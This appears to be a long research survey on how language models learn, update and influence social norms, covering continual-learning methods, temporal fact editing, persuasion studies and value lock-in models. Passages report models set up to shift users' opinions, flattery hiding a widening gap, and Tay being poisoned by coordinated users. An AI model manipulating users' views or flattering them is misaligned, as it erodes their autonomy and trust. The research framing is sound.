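The researchers compared two kinds of memory. In the first, the learner updated its notes at every turn, recording what the character seemed to believe and want. In the second, it reviewed the transcript and its score after the conversation, then wrote down general norms or revised earlier ones. Before each new scene, the software added the notes from the two most similar past scenes to the prompt. The table shows average reputation scores, which cover the second and third rounds for the versions with memory.

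| Learner | No memory | Notes at every turn | Notes after each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| Gemma4-E2B | −0.06 | −0.02 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Llama3-8B | −0.13 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Llama3-3B | −0.18 | −0.23 | −0.06 |

Notes written after each conversation helped all six models, but notes written at every turn made both Llama models worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent updates amplify chance details of a conversation. Most of the improvement came by the second round. The notes helped less in scenes new to the learner, where they improved scores by 0.12 points for Gemma4-E4B and 0.06 for Qwen3-8B.

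The researchers checked whether the learners had found the right norms by comparing the vectors of the inferred norms with those of the true ones. The inferred norms were much more similar to the true ones than randomly paired norms from the same culture were to each other, but they often had the right topic and missed the specific rule. In one Japanese scene, the true norm was that the host commonly greets everyone with a short speech before business begins, but the learner wrote that guests should respect the host's pace.

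Models that found a norm did not necessarily follow it. Most models' notes were closer to the true norms for China than for New Zealand, yet their reputation scores were among the lowest in China and among the highest in New Zealand.

A small extra test comes closest to testing a changed norm. The researchers rewrote 15 norms to be unexpected, such as showing respect to children rather than to elders, and removed any mention of a country. Gemma4-E4B scored −0.42 without memory and −0.03 with it. The notes helped it with norms it couldn't have learned in training, but it still broke norms slightly more often than it fully observed them.

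No norm changed during the experiment, so it can't show whether a learner would notice a change and drop its old notes. The norms came from the Cultural Atlas and CultureBank, and one model, Gemma, played every character, so the learners were adapting to Gemma's portrayal of Japan. Every character also enforced the scene's norms consistently, whereas real colleagues disagree, hide their annoyance, refuse requests for unrelated reasons and don't give a score afterwards. An agent that met three unusually strict managers could record their preferences as a national norm, and people could also mislead it on purpose.

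### Assumptions that nobody asks about

Supplied text has clear advantages over training. An editor can correct a guide the day someone finds a mistake, anyone can read what it says, and restoring the old version completely undoes a change. But the text doesn't always explain a model's answer. With some versions of the knowledge base, a model correctly chose Coffee as Ethiopia's most popular team even though no retrieved entry mentioned the club.

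The main weakness is that the model's old assumptions return whenever the right text is missing. A model usually has to recognise that something may have changed before it looks for newer text. *BlindToChange* (Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi, 2026) gives the example of the Bayeux Tapestry Museum in Normandy, which is closed until October 2027. Gemini 3.1 Pro searched and found the closure when asked whether the museum would be open, but it recommended the museum without checking when asked for a five-day itinerary in Normandy.

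Their benchmark measures this gap with people who have recently died or left office. A direct question asks whether a person is still alive. An indirect question might ask who could write the foreword to a book for which that person was once an obvious choice. The researchers kept only indirect questions for which the model named the person every time when it couldn't search. They then tested eight leading models with web search. Even at high reasoning effort, accuracy on deaths was typically 27.5 percentage points lower for indirect questions than for direct ones. For people who had left office, the gap was 15 points. Models often failed because they never searched for the person's current status.

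The gap may well be wider for norms, because most changes in manners don't make the news the way deaths and resignations do. If someone asks for help with an email about working from home on Fridays, a model that still associates home working with laziness may write an apologetic email without looking anything up, because the person didn't ask whether home working is acceptable.

Stating the date in the prompt can help when the newer knowledge is already in the model's weights. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examined cases in which models gave an outdated fact although they could also produce the current one. When the prompt began with a date, the models gave the current fact in 61–81% of these cases. That study covered facts such as who holds a position, and naming a year helped much less with the survey questions in ChronoCulture. A developer could instead add a guide to every prompt,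 but a guide to all the norms of every country would be far too long, so something would still have to select the norms relevant to an email about Fridays.

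## Which update suits which kind of change

Training new knowledge into a model's weights and supplying it as text both have weaknesses, and the better choice may depend on how the world has changed. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, tests this by updating one model in eight ways under several kinds of change. None of the changes concerned norms, but in one test individual facts changed from month to month, as a norm can when it shifts suddenly. In another, a faint pattern drifted over six years.

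### Eight ways to update one model

The researchers used Qwen3-8B, a small open model with eight billion weights, and switched off its option to reason before answering. At each stage of every test, a method received new material and could change the model's prompt, its weights or a separate memory.

| Method | How it updates the model |
|---|---|
| GEPA | A language model rewrites the standing instructions in the prompt, and the best-scoring version goes on to the next stage. |
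| ACE | A language model adds and removes notes in a written playbook that accompanies every question. |
| SFT | Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all the weights to make the right answers more likely. |
| SDFT | Self-distillation trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own answers from the previous stage. |
| GRPO | In this form of reinforcement learning, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. |
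| SDPO | The model answers each question several times, and training favours the better answers over the worse ones. |
| Cartridges | The weights stay frozen, and training condenses the new material into a small memory that the software loads before each question. |
| In-place TTT | The model adjusts some of its weights while reading an input and resets them before the next one. |

The study cites a paper on self-distillation for SDPO but describes the method as training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it is unclear which approach the SDPO results support.

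### Backward and forward transfer

To find out what each update gained and lost, researchers test the model on the questions from every stage, including the stages still to come. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed recording the results in a table of accuracies. The entry R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on stage j after it has trained on stage i. The Berkeley study adds a row 0 for the model before any update. With K stages, it calculates two averages:

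- backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over stages 1 to K − 1
- forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over stages 2 to K

Backward transfer compares the final score on an old stage with the score just after training on it, so a negative value means that the model has forgotten something. Forward transfer shows whether earlier updates helped with a stage before the model had trained on it. Suppose a developer updates a model with three survey waves, one after another, and gets these invented scores:

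| | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Wave 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| After training on wave 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| After training on wave 2 | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| After training on wave 3 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.74 |

The score on wave 1 fell from 0.70 to 0.55, and the score on wave 2 fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Backward transfer is the average of these changes, −0.15 and −0.08, which is −0.115. The model's score on wave 2 rose from 0.45 originally to 0.50 just before it trained on that wave. Its score on wave 3 rose from 0.40 originally to 0.48 just before it trained on wave 3. Forward transfer is the average of these gains, 0.05 and 0.08, which is 0.065.

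The model's final score on wave 1 is still higher than the 0.50 it started with, so negative backward transfer doesn't mean that the updates made the model worse overall.

Other papers define forward transfer differently. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato subtract an untrained network's score, not a working model's. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of software that detects malicious code, subtracts nothing and averages all scores on stages the model has not yet reached. This second definition would give the invented model 0.467 instead of 0.065, so figures from different papers are often not comparable.

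### Changed facts and slow drift

For the test of changed facts, the researchers compared copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first day of each of the next three months. They took 500 changed facts for training and 50 for testing from each of the three periods between copies. They also tested 50 facts that had stayed the same throughout, such as the city where Jibra'il Dallal died (Aleppo). An answer counted as correct if its F1 score, a measure of how well its words match those of the right answer, was at least 0.5. For example, "Buenos Aires Province" scores 0.8 if the right answer is "Buenos Aires".

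To test slow drift, the model read annual reports that American companies file with the stock market regulator and predicted whether each company's share price would be higher or lower 30 days later. The six stages covered 2015 to 2020, each with about 500 reports for training and 50 for testing. A report's wording barely predicts the share price, and some patterns from before the pandemic later stopped holding. Before training, the model was right about half the time.

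The table shows the results for four of the methods. For company reports, past years include the one the model has just trained on.

| Method | Changed facts | Stable facts | Company reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Largest gains, scoring 0.18 in the first period and 0.24 in the third | Fell from 0.32 to 0.26 | Got worse on future years |
| SDFT | No gain | Fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | About 0.50 on past years, rising to 0.62 on future ones |
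| GRPO | 1.6 points above the original model on average | No clear loss | Got worse on past and future years |
| Cartridges | 0.8 points below the original model on average | Little change | 0.55–0.58 on past and future years |

GEPA can write a new fact straight into the prompt, but that fact is then included with every question, even unrelated ones. SDFT keeps the model close to its earlier answers, which helps when a weak pattern has to build up over years but makes it harder to replace an answer. GRPO depends on its reward, which is clear for a changed fact because there is one right answer. A share price rises or falls for many reasons unrelated to the report, so training on it often rewards a lucky guess.

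These explanations are plausible, but the score differences they try to explain are small. Each test has 50 questions, so one question counts for two percentage points. GEPA's loss on stable facts is three questions, and GRPO's average gain on changed facts is less than one. In its best period, GRPO gained 6.2 points, or about three questions. The data on company reports end in 2020, so the last score for future years comes from only that year's 50 reports. SDFT's score of 0.62 is equivalent to 31 correct answers, and coin tosses would get at least that many about 6% of the time.

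The set-up may also have favoured some methods. GEPA chose its prompts by their scores on validation facts, and the study lists no separate set of changed facts for the final test. The other methods learned from the 500 training facts or from Wikipedia articles. If the 50 test facts were not among those 500, fine-tuning on the training facts could hardly have taught the model the test answers. Cartridges had an advantage on stable facts because the researchers deliberately included articles about those facts in its source material.

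The most striking result, SDFT's damage to stable facts, disappeared in a cleaner test described in an appendix. Many of the supposed changes on Wikipedia were only reformatted names or reordered lists. The researchers removed these, had a language model check that the remaining edits were real updates, and gave partial credit for partly correct answers. SDFT still failed to learn the changed facts in this test. GRPO and SDPO both scored about 0.22 on the last period's changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the original model, with little or no loss on stable facts. The evidence that reinforcement learning suits changed facts is therefore stronger than the evidence that self-distillation damages stable ones.

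Two further tests involved learning new skills. In the first, the model learned to use software tools, then moved to finance and then to biology. GEPA improved quickly on finance but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting score in all three subjects. In the second test, models carried out chains of tasks in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the one before. An ACE playbook raised a larger model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%, so written notes can evidently help a lot when the procedure stays the same.

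*Denser ≠ Better* (2026), which examines the limits of self-distillation over successive rounds of training, also found that reinforcement learning can build up skills. A four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained with GRPO on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. Its score on a difficult mathematics test rose from 44.7% after the mathematics stage to 57.3% after the other three. Later training therefore improved an earlier skill, an effect called positive backward transfer. But mathematics doesn't go out of date, so the result can't show how well GRPO replaces an old answer.

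### How much of the past to keep

Developers who train a model further also have to decide how much old material to replay. *To Retain or to Adapt?* (Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues, 2026) compared two extremes, a model trained on everything it had seen so far and one that started afresh at each stage with only the newest data. The table shows their average performance during training on a scale from 0 to 1.

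| Kind of change | All data so far | Newest data only |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of ten kinds of subject, changing gradually from 2004 to 2014 | 0.681 | 0.465 |
| Five unrelated collections of images | 0.430 | 0.470 |
| Ten tasks for a simulated robot arm | 0.274 | 0.514 |

Old data helped when change was gradual and hurt when it was abrupt. The first result overstates the benefit of old data, though, because developers don't reset a language model's weights before updating it. With four times as much training at each stage, the model that started afresh had more time to learn, and the advantage of keeping all the old data fell from 0.216 to about 0.10.

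Their mathematical analysis, which uses a simpler kind of model, finds that the best data to keep depends on the type of gradual change. If the right answer moves around within fixed limits, keeping all the data is best in the long run. If it wanders at random and can end up anywhere, the best choice is a window of recent stages. If it moves steadily in one direction, only the newest stage is worth keeping. The best window also depends on how long each stage lasts. In simulations of random wandering, it was 173 stages when each stage lasted one training step and one stage when each lasted 1,000.

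This would favour discarding old surveys when cohort replacement moves a norm steadily in one direction. But Lanzillota and colleagues measure only how well a model handles the present, and they accept that training on all the data remains the standard where remembering the past is itself a goal. Remembering past norms does matter, because people also ask about them.

### Why norms need two tests

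After a norm changes, a model should still give the old answer to a question that names an old year, but give the new answer to a question that names no year. An update can achieve either one without the other. Suppose 40% of employees approved of working from home in 2015 and 70% approve now. On a yes-or-no question, the normalised Wasserstein distance is the difference between the two shares. The table gives the errors of four invented models.

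| Model | Answer for 2015 | Answer with no year | Error for 2015 | Error with no year | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Old answer overwritten | 70% | 70% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Old and new blended | 55% | 55% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Knows both | 40% | 70% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first three models have the same average error, although they need different remedies. Backward transfer has a similar problem. A drop in a model's score on the 2015 survey after an update is forgetting if the questions name 2015, but it may be what the developer wanted if they name no year.

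Some methods for updating facts pass only one of the tests. In *History Matters*, Yin, Jiang and colleagues (2023) edited facts such as the name of a country's leader, then asked models about both the new period and the old one. After edits with ROME, the method that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the models answered correctly 99.99% of the time about the current period but only 2.4% of the time about the earlier one. Editing in the old and new facts together, each with its dates, substantially improved the models' recall of the earlier facts.

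In *RAG or Learning?*, Liu, Cao and Li (2026) found the same conflict with fine-tuning and retrieval. They asked 111 questions about events before 2024 and 513 about single changes in 2024 and 2025, after the models' training cutoffs.

| Model and method | Before 2024 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no update | 46.0% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned with LoRA | 35.1% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o, no update | 61.3% | 14.8% |
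| GPT-4o, ordinary retrieval | 9.9% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o, Chronos | 64.0% | 96.3% |

The large loss with ordinary retrieval occurred partly because the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts, and the collection contained nothing from before 2024. Chronos, the researchers' own system, arranges the facts it finds on a timeline and also lets the model add facts about earlier years from its training. Without this last step, accuracy on the older questions fell to 6.3%. A developer who supplies a guide to current norms should therefore avoid instructing the model to use only that guide.

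### Matching updates to norms

These experiments tested facts, share prices, images and skills, so applying their results to norms is an inference. The four kinds of change in norms seem to need different updates.

Norms that have barely moved need no update. A model will still be updated for other reasons, and replay can then protect its existing knowledge. Instructions that accompany every question, like GEPA's, are a poor fit because an instruction about office work could affect an answer about funerals. Retrieval can limit this by adding the instruction only when a question concerns office work.

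Slow drift is usually smaller than the chance differences between consecutive survey waves, so a method that adjusted fully to each new wave would mostly learn noise. SDFT would be useful here because it pulls answers towards earlier ones, and the company reports offer weak support for this. Training on dated results from several waves at once should also help.

After a sudden shift, the first step should be to correct the text the model receives, because an editor can do that years before survey results come out. Once the results are out, training can add the new norm to the weights, where it can influence answers even when nobody thinks to look it up. The form of the training material matters, because a model that had only memorised "70% approve of home working" might still write an apologetic email to the boss about working from home. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its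 Weights?* (2026) reports that models trained on bare statements of invented facts could recite them much better than use them, and that varied restatements cut the gap from 27.4 points to 5.4.

GRPO's results on changed facts suggest that reinforcement learning could work for this training, but the reward would need careful design. Suppose 60% of people approve of a practice, and the model earns a point whenever its answer matches that of a randomly chosen person. Always answering "approve" earns 0.60 points on average, while answering "approve" 60% of the time earns only 0.52 (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Training would teach the model to give the majority view every time. It would be better to ask the model what percentage of people hold each view and reward it for coming close to the survey results.

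Overwriting does the most harm when a change is later reversed, because an earlier answer may become correct again. In an example from Liu and colleagues' questions about 2024, the title of world's richest person passed from Elon Musk to Bernard Arnault, then to Jeff Bezos, back to Arnault and back to Musk between January and June. A model updated with WISE, an editing method designed for repeated changes, answered "Elon Musk" for all five dates and was right about two, while Chronos was right about all five.

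A dated record outside the weights therefore looks like the best choice for a norm that has reversed, although Chronos's settings would have to change. Chronos gives a bonus to facts from around the date in the question, and a fact from a year outside the period the question covers gets only 13% of the full bonus. That suits a list of billionaires, but the nearest survey of a norm may be five years from that period.

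### An experiment on norms

Updating a model with one survey wave after another is the obvious way to check these inferences. Saha and colleagues suggest training models to predict changes in response distributions but leave this to future work.

The closest precedent is *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which trained models on text from each century from the 13th to the 21st to stand in for the people of the time. Its PG-Follow challenge tests whether an AI system can keep up as the simulated people's values change, by comparing summaries of the system's values and theirs along 19 dimensions. However, there are no surveys from the 13th century, so nobody can check whether the simulated people resemble the real ones.

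*NormGym* (2026) tests how agents learn an unfamiliar community's norms by interacting with it. The agents learned from breaking norms themselves but failed to learn from watching others break or follow them. Training them to predict which actions were permissible for themselves and for others helped somewhat. Learning a new community's norms is a different problem from replacing an old norm while remembering it.

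A test of changing norms could use Waves 4 to 7 of the World Values Survey as its stages and hold back Wave 8. Today's models can't have learned that wave's unpublished results, though the researchers would have to leave out countries such as Greece that have released theirs early. For European countries, the test could also hold back the European Values Study's *Survey 2026*, whose fieldwork began in December 2025.

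The starting model also matters, because most current models have already been trained on text about Waves 4 to 7. For a model trained only on text from before 2014, like the ones Li and colleagues began with in TiC-LM, at least Wave 7 would be new. At each stage, every method would receive the same dated articles and the results for half of the survey questions. The other half would appear only in the tests, so that a method couldn't score well by memorising the results without learning how the society had changed. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to expect that models could predict the hidden half. Training on response distributions reduced the gap between models' predictions and people's answers by up to 46%, and the improvement carried over to surveys and groups outside the training data. Predicting answers in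 a later wave could be harder.

After each update, the researchers would ask every question once for each wave's year and once with no year. They would measure accuracy as one minus the normalised Wasserstein distance. They would put the results for the dated questions in a table like the invented one and use it to calculate backward and forward transfer. They would compare the undated answers only with the newest wave. They would also check whether each update did better than two simple forecasts, one that repeats the last wave and one that extends the trend.

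The researchers would report results separately for stable norms, slow drift, sudden shifts and reversals, because an overall average would mostly reflect the norms that hardly moved. The stable questions would serve as controls, and there should be far more than 50 of them. ChronoCulture has thousands of stable pairs, enough to detect much smaller losses. Identifying reversals takes at least three waves, which are available for the countries that Daryani and colleagues studied. The researchers would also need yearly polls to identify sudden shifts.

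They should also repeat the test on models of different sizes, with and without reasoning. The eight methods might rank differently on a model larger than Qwen3-8B, as the Berkeley study acknowledges. Testing small models needn't take much computing. Each training stage in that study took at most an hour on a machine with eight H100 chips, so the longest wait would probably be for Wave 8.

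## When models influence the norms they follow

A language model learns norms from what people write, and it can also change what they write. Suppose a model trained on old text tells thousands of employees that asking to work from home looks bad. Some of them drop the idea, and a few come to agree that home working is unprofessional. Their later emails and posts reflect this view, and developers train the next model on that text, which contains more support for the old norm than it would have otherwise. If this loop were strong enough to stop a society's values from adapting, it would cause value lock-in.

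There is good evidence that models can change people's opinions, and some evidence that they change what people write. The evidence that the whole loop slows social change is much weaker.

### How far models move opinions

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to argue for one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a survey afterwards.

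A later study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. Warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, as Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports, and the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did.

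Writers can shift in this way without accepting anything they disagree with. In *Reactive Writers* (2026), participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected the ideas they saw.

Conversations with a model can also have a large effect. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model. A conversation with GPT-4o moved them 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model. That is a 41% larger effect, which implies that the conversation moved them about ten points in total. A month later, 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained.

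Models can also change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), people who had talked to a persuasive model were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a change in opinion doesn't reliably predict a change in behaviour. The participants were also paid, and people may give a chatbot less attention in ordinary life.

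In all these experiments, researchers had told the model to take a side or had biased its suggestions. An outdated assistant has no such instructions, so its effect is probably smaller. It may also work differently, by agreeing with people. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people used a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or presented both sides. Opinions changed for 59% of those whose chatbot disagreed, 33% of those whose chatbot agreed and 31% of those whose chatbot presented both sides. The groups were too small to establish a difference between disagreeing and agreeing, but an assistant that mostly agrees with its users may well leave their views where they were. Effects on broader values may also fade, since *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) found that talking to models shifted people's priorities towards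 personal concerns only temporarily.

A model could prolong an old norm without changing anyone's private opinion. In the Riyadh experiment, for example, an assistant that gave husbands an outdated figure for how many other men supported wives working could have prolonged their misunderstanding. None of the persuasion experiments measured what participants believed about other people's views, which matters more for a norm than their private opinions.

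### From people's text to the next model

AI help can change the written record even when writers' views stay the same. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) found that a writing assistant made Indian writers' text more Western. According to a summary in *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), their descriptions of Indian festivals and foods became more generic or exotic. A model trained on such text would learn less about Indian customs, even though the writers knew as much as before. AI help can also give readers a false impression of what a writer thinks. As its title says, *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) is about this problem.

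In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the whole loop and argue that it will eventually lead people to settle on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly shift. In their mathematical model, a group of users and one AI system try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each user keeps making noisy measurements. The AI combines the users' beliefs and announces the result, which each user combines with their own measurements.

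The users' mistake is to treat the announcement as independent evidence, when it already contains their own earlier beliefs. They count the same evidence twice, the AI learns from their inflated confidence, and the next announcement sounds more certain still. Beliefs lock in when:

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1

Here N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is the weight the AI gives each user's belief, and λ₂ is the weight each user gives the AI's. The product is the factor by which confidence grows on each trip around the loop. If it is below 1, the extra confidence dies away and everyone eventually finds the truth. If it is above 1, the extra confidence grows faster than real evidence can accumulate, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 when both weights are only slightly more than 0.1.

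That threshold assumes that the AI adds up everyone's confidence, which makes it look alarmingly low for a chatbot with millions of users. If the AI averaged everyone's confidence instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1) and the product would equal λ₂. Beliefs would then lock in only if users gave the AI's belief more weight than its stated confidence warranted. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

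Norms also differ from the quantity in this model because they have no true value independent of what people believe. If everyone mistakenly believes that others disapprove of home working and behaves accordingly, that belief creates a norm against it.

The researchers also simulated the loop with 100 agents, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents started with opinions taken from Reddit, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an authority that had read all their opinions, then revised their own. On all four topics, initially varied opinions clustered near one extreme. However, the agents were told to trust the authority and received no new evidence, so the set-up strongly favoured this result.

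Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in real users' messages from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations with ChatGPT models over a year. If new models trained on recent human data narrow people's thinking, variety should start to fall faster when a new version arrives. On the main measure, this happened at all three version changes. Over the year, though, variety fell among messages to GPT-4 and rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

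The researchers call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. People may have used each new version for different tasks, and what they type into a chatbot is a limited guide to what they believe. The data also can't show whether the new versions had learned from views that older versions had influenced, which a feedback loop would require.

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) argues that user feedback can make models diverge if people with different politics choose different ones. Each group might then have its own feedback loop, and a norm could stay fixed in one group while it changed in another.

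### A mathematical model of people trying to keep up

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, deal with values that should change because society is changing. The three Google DeepMind researchers give every person a personal AI assistant and represent each pair with three positions in a space of values:

- V is the user's current values.
- M is the assistant's record of the user's values, built up from past behaviour.
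- E is the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best in society as it is now.

In its simplest form, the model has two update rules:

V(t + 1) = V(t) + a(M(t) − V(t)) + w(E(t) − V(t))

M(t + 1) = M(t) + l(V(t) − M(t))

At each step, the assistant pulls the user towards its record with strength a, while experience of society pulls the user towards E with strength w. The assistant updates its record at learning rate l. The paper's term for a is "alignment strength", but a measures how much the assistant influences the user, not how well it serves them.

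Suppose that E moves at a constant speed v, like a norm that drifts steadily. V and M end up moving at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. The assistant closes a fraction l of the gap between M and V at each step, so it can keep pace only if that gap is v/l. Its pull therefore sets the user back by av/l per step. Society's pull has to make up for this and also move the user forward by v:

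w × lag = v + av/l

lag = v(a + l) / (lw)

At the paper's default settings of a = 0.1, l = 0.1 and w = 0.05, the lag is 40v, so users hold the values that suited society 40 steps ago. With no pull from the assistant, they would be 20 steps behind. Doubling the learning rate to 0.2 reduces the lag to 30 steps, which is still worse than having no assistant.

The assistant also slows recovery from a sudden change. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a large shock and followed the population for another 120 steps. With a pull of 0.1, the population recovered quickly, but with a pull of 0.5 it became "trapped in a persistent state of high maladaptation". The update rules imply that after those 120 steps the first population had closed 94% of the gap and the second about 63%, but that the second would also reach 94% after roughly 350 steps. The paper also proves that the effects of any shock eventually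 fade, so lock-in in this model is a long delay, whereas in the model by Qiu and colleagues it is permanent.

The delay could still slow society itself. In an extension of the model, E is partly made by people, because institutions respond to what the average person values. If outside forces such as new technology would move E at speed u on their own, its actual speed is:

v = u / (1 + (k/w)(1 + a/l))

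Here k is how strongly institutions respond to people. If k is 0.05 and the other settings are at their defaults, society changes at half the rate u without the assistants' pull and at a third of u with it. The researchers call this double stagnation.

### Does more influence always do harm?

Tomašev and colleagues prove that, under steady drift, any increase in the assistant's pull makes the user and assistant worse off overall. They assume that people use an assistant less when its record doesn't match their values. But the gap between the record and the user's values is v/l however strong the pull is, so it doesn't warn users that they and the assistant are falling further behind society. They call this a trust trap. Flattery makes it worse by hiding even that gap.

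The proof depends on an assistant that learns only from the user's past. Such an assistant is always behind the user, so it can only pull the user backwards. Suppose instead that it learned about society directly, for example from new surveys, and that the second rule became:

M(t + 1) = M(t) + l(E(t) − M(t))

The same reasoning then gives a lag of v(a + l) / (l(a + w)), which is 13.3 steps at the default settings, compared with 20 without an assistant. A stronger pull now shortens the lag whenever l is greater than w, meaning that the assistant learns about society faster than the user would alone. The table shows how much the lag depends on the assistant's source of information.

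| Assistant | User's lag in steps |
|---|---|
| Has no influence | 20 |
| Learns from the user | 40 |
| Learns from the user twice as fast | 30 |
| Learns from the user and also supplies half of what the user sees of society | 90 |
| Learns from society directly | 13.3 |
| Learns from society directly, but at a fifth of the speed | 40 |
| Always knows society's current values | 6.7 |

The fourth row uses another of the paper's extensions, in which people see part of the world through their assistant. This is the most worrying case because the assistant both pulls users towards their past and hides evidence that society has changed.

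Real assistants learn both from their users and from text about everyone else. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) suggests that they could often help, as when someone moves to a new country and doesn't know what is acceptable on a bus. But predicting current norms is different from noticing change, and models' descriptions of countries lag years behind the latest surveys. Whether models speed up or slow down people's adjustment to changing norms depends on how outdated people's own picture of society is, which surveys seldom measure.

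Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its pull on the user when the user is far from E and restores it once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, this let users move away from their old values. However, measuring the user's distance from E requires locating E, and a system that could do that could simply tell the user where E is. The researchers accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

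The simulations include no births or deaths, which limits what they can show about slow change. If a norm changes mainly because younger people replace older ones, an assistant that kept every adult's values from changing would hardly slow the change. An assistant that taught old norms to teenagers could slow it much more, but the simulations leave this out.

The proof's other key assumption is that being close to E is good. The researchers acknowledge that some changes are harmful, such as an erosion of human rights protections, and that keeping older values could then protect people. Their equations treat harmful and beneficial changes alike, so a developer can't use them to decide which changes a model should adopt.

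### Reporting a norm and acting on it

A model can report growing support for army rule without favouring army rule in its advice. Developers can therefore update a model's knowledge as soon as they have good evidence and decide separately whether its behaviour should change.

The two are harder to separate when a model acts on a person's behalf. If it writes an email asking to work from home on Fridays, it has to choose between an apologetic and a matter-of-fact tone, and either choice follows a norm. Even a plain report can affect what people do, as when the men in Riyadh acted on a single figure.

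Models also express approval and disapproval. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out that chatbots already challenge users' assumptions and refuse requests, which some people experience as a rebuke. They argue that such judgements will influence what a culture considers appropriate if enough people read them. A government could even require every chatbot to scold rude users, which the researchers find rather dystopian.

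An assistant that copied human norms exactly could still behave in ways that people consider wrong for an assistant. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested people's expectations of models with two games about sharing money. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to divide a sum. In the Ultimatum Game, the other player can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. People judged that a model making the first move or deciding alone for someone should be neither stingy nor too generous. They did not object to a model enforcing fairness when it responded to offers.

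### Which changes should a model adopt?

Leibo and colleagues argue for following norms as they change. In their view, members of a society disagree deeply about values and always will, and the society holds together despite this because it has ways of settling conflicts, including a common sense of what is appropriate. An assistant that ignored this would cause friction wherever people used it. Developers who held it to their own idea of good behaviour would also be imposing their values on everyone else.

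In the DeepMind model, suppose that two groups have ideal values of +1 and −1, and that developers give every assistant a fixed set of values at 0. If each assistant gives equal weight to these and to its user's values, and the other settings keep their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5, which halves the difference between them even if they never meet.

Stanczak and colleagues add that changing and clashing values are a good sign, because they show that people are still questioning their norms. They want the communities that a model affects to help decide how it should behave, through repeated rounds of feedback.

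But a norm that spreads can still be wrong. An assistant that followed German norms in 1938 would have learned to exclude Jewish neighbours. Fixing an assistant's values is not safe either, because one with the prevailing values of Virginia in 1800 would have kept defending slavery. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a shared sense of what is appropriate can stabilise bad behaviour as well as good. To address this, they rely mainly on legitimate procedures for choosing norms, but these procedures can still produce bad norms.

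Evidence that a norm has changed can also be false. In 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users coordinated to teach it offensive language, and it could not distinguish reliable users from unreliable ones. Anyone who wanted to shift a modern assistant's norms could try this with thousands of fake accounts.

A false signal can also arise without any attacker. Leibo and colleagues expect that most new text on the internet will soon be written at least partly by models. A model trained on that text would learn norms from other models, and those norms could drift away from what people value. In one simulation by Tomašev and colleagues, two users had no contact with each other, but their assistants learned from each other's output. The assistants converged faster than they adapted to their own users.

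### Learning a norm before acting on it

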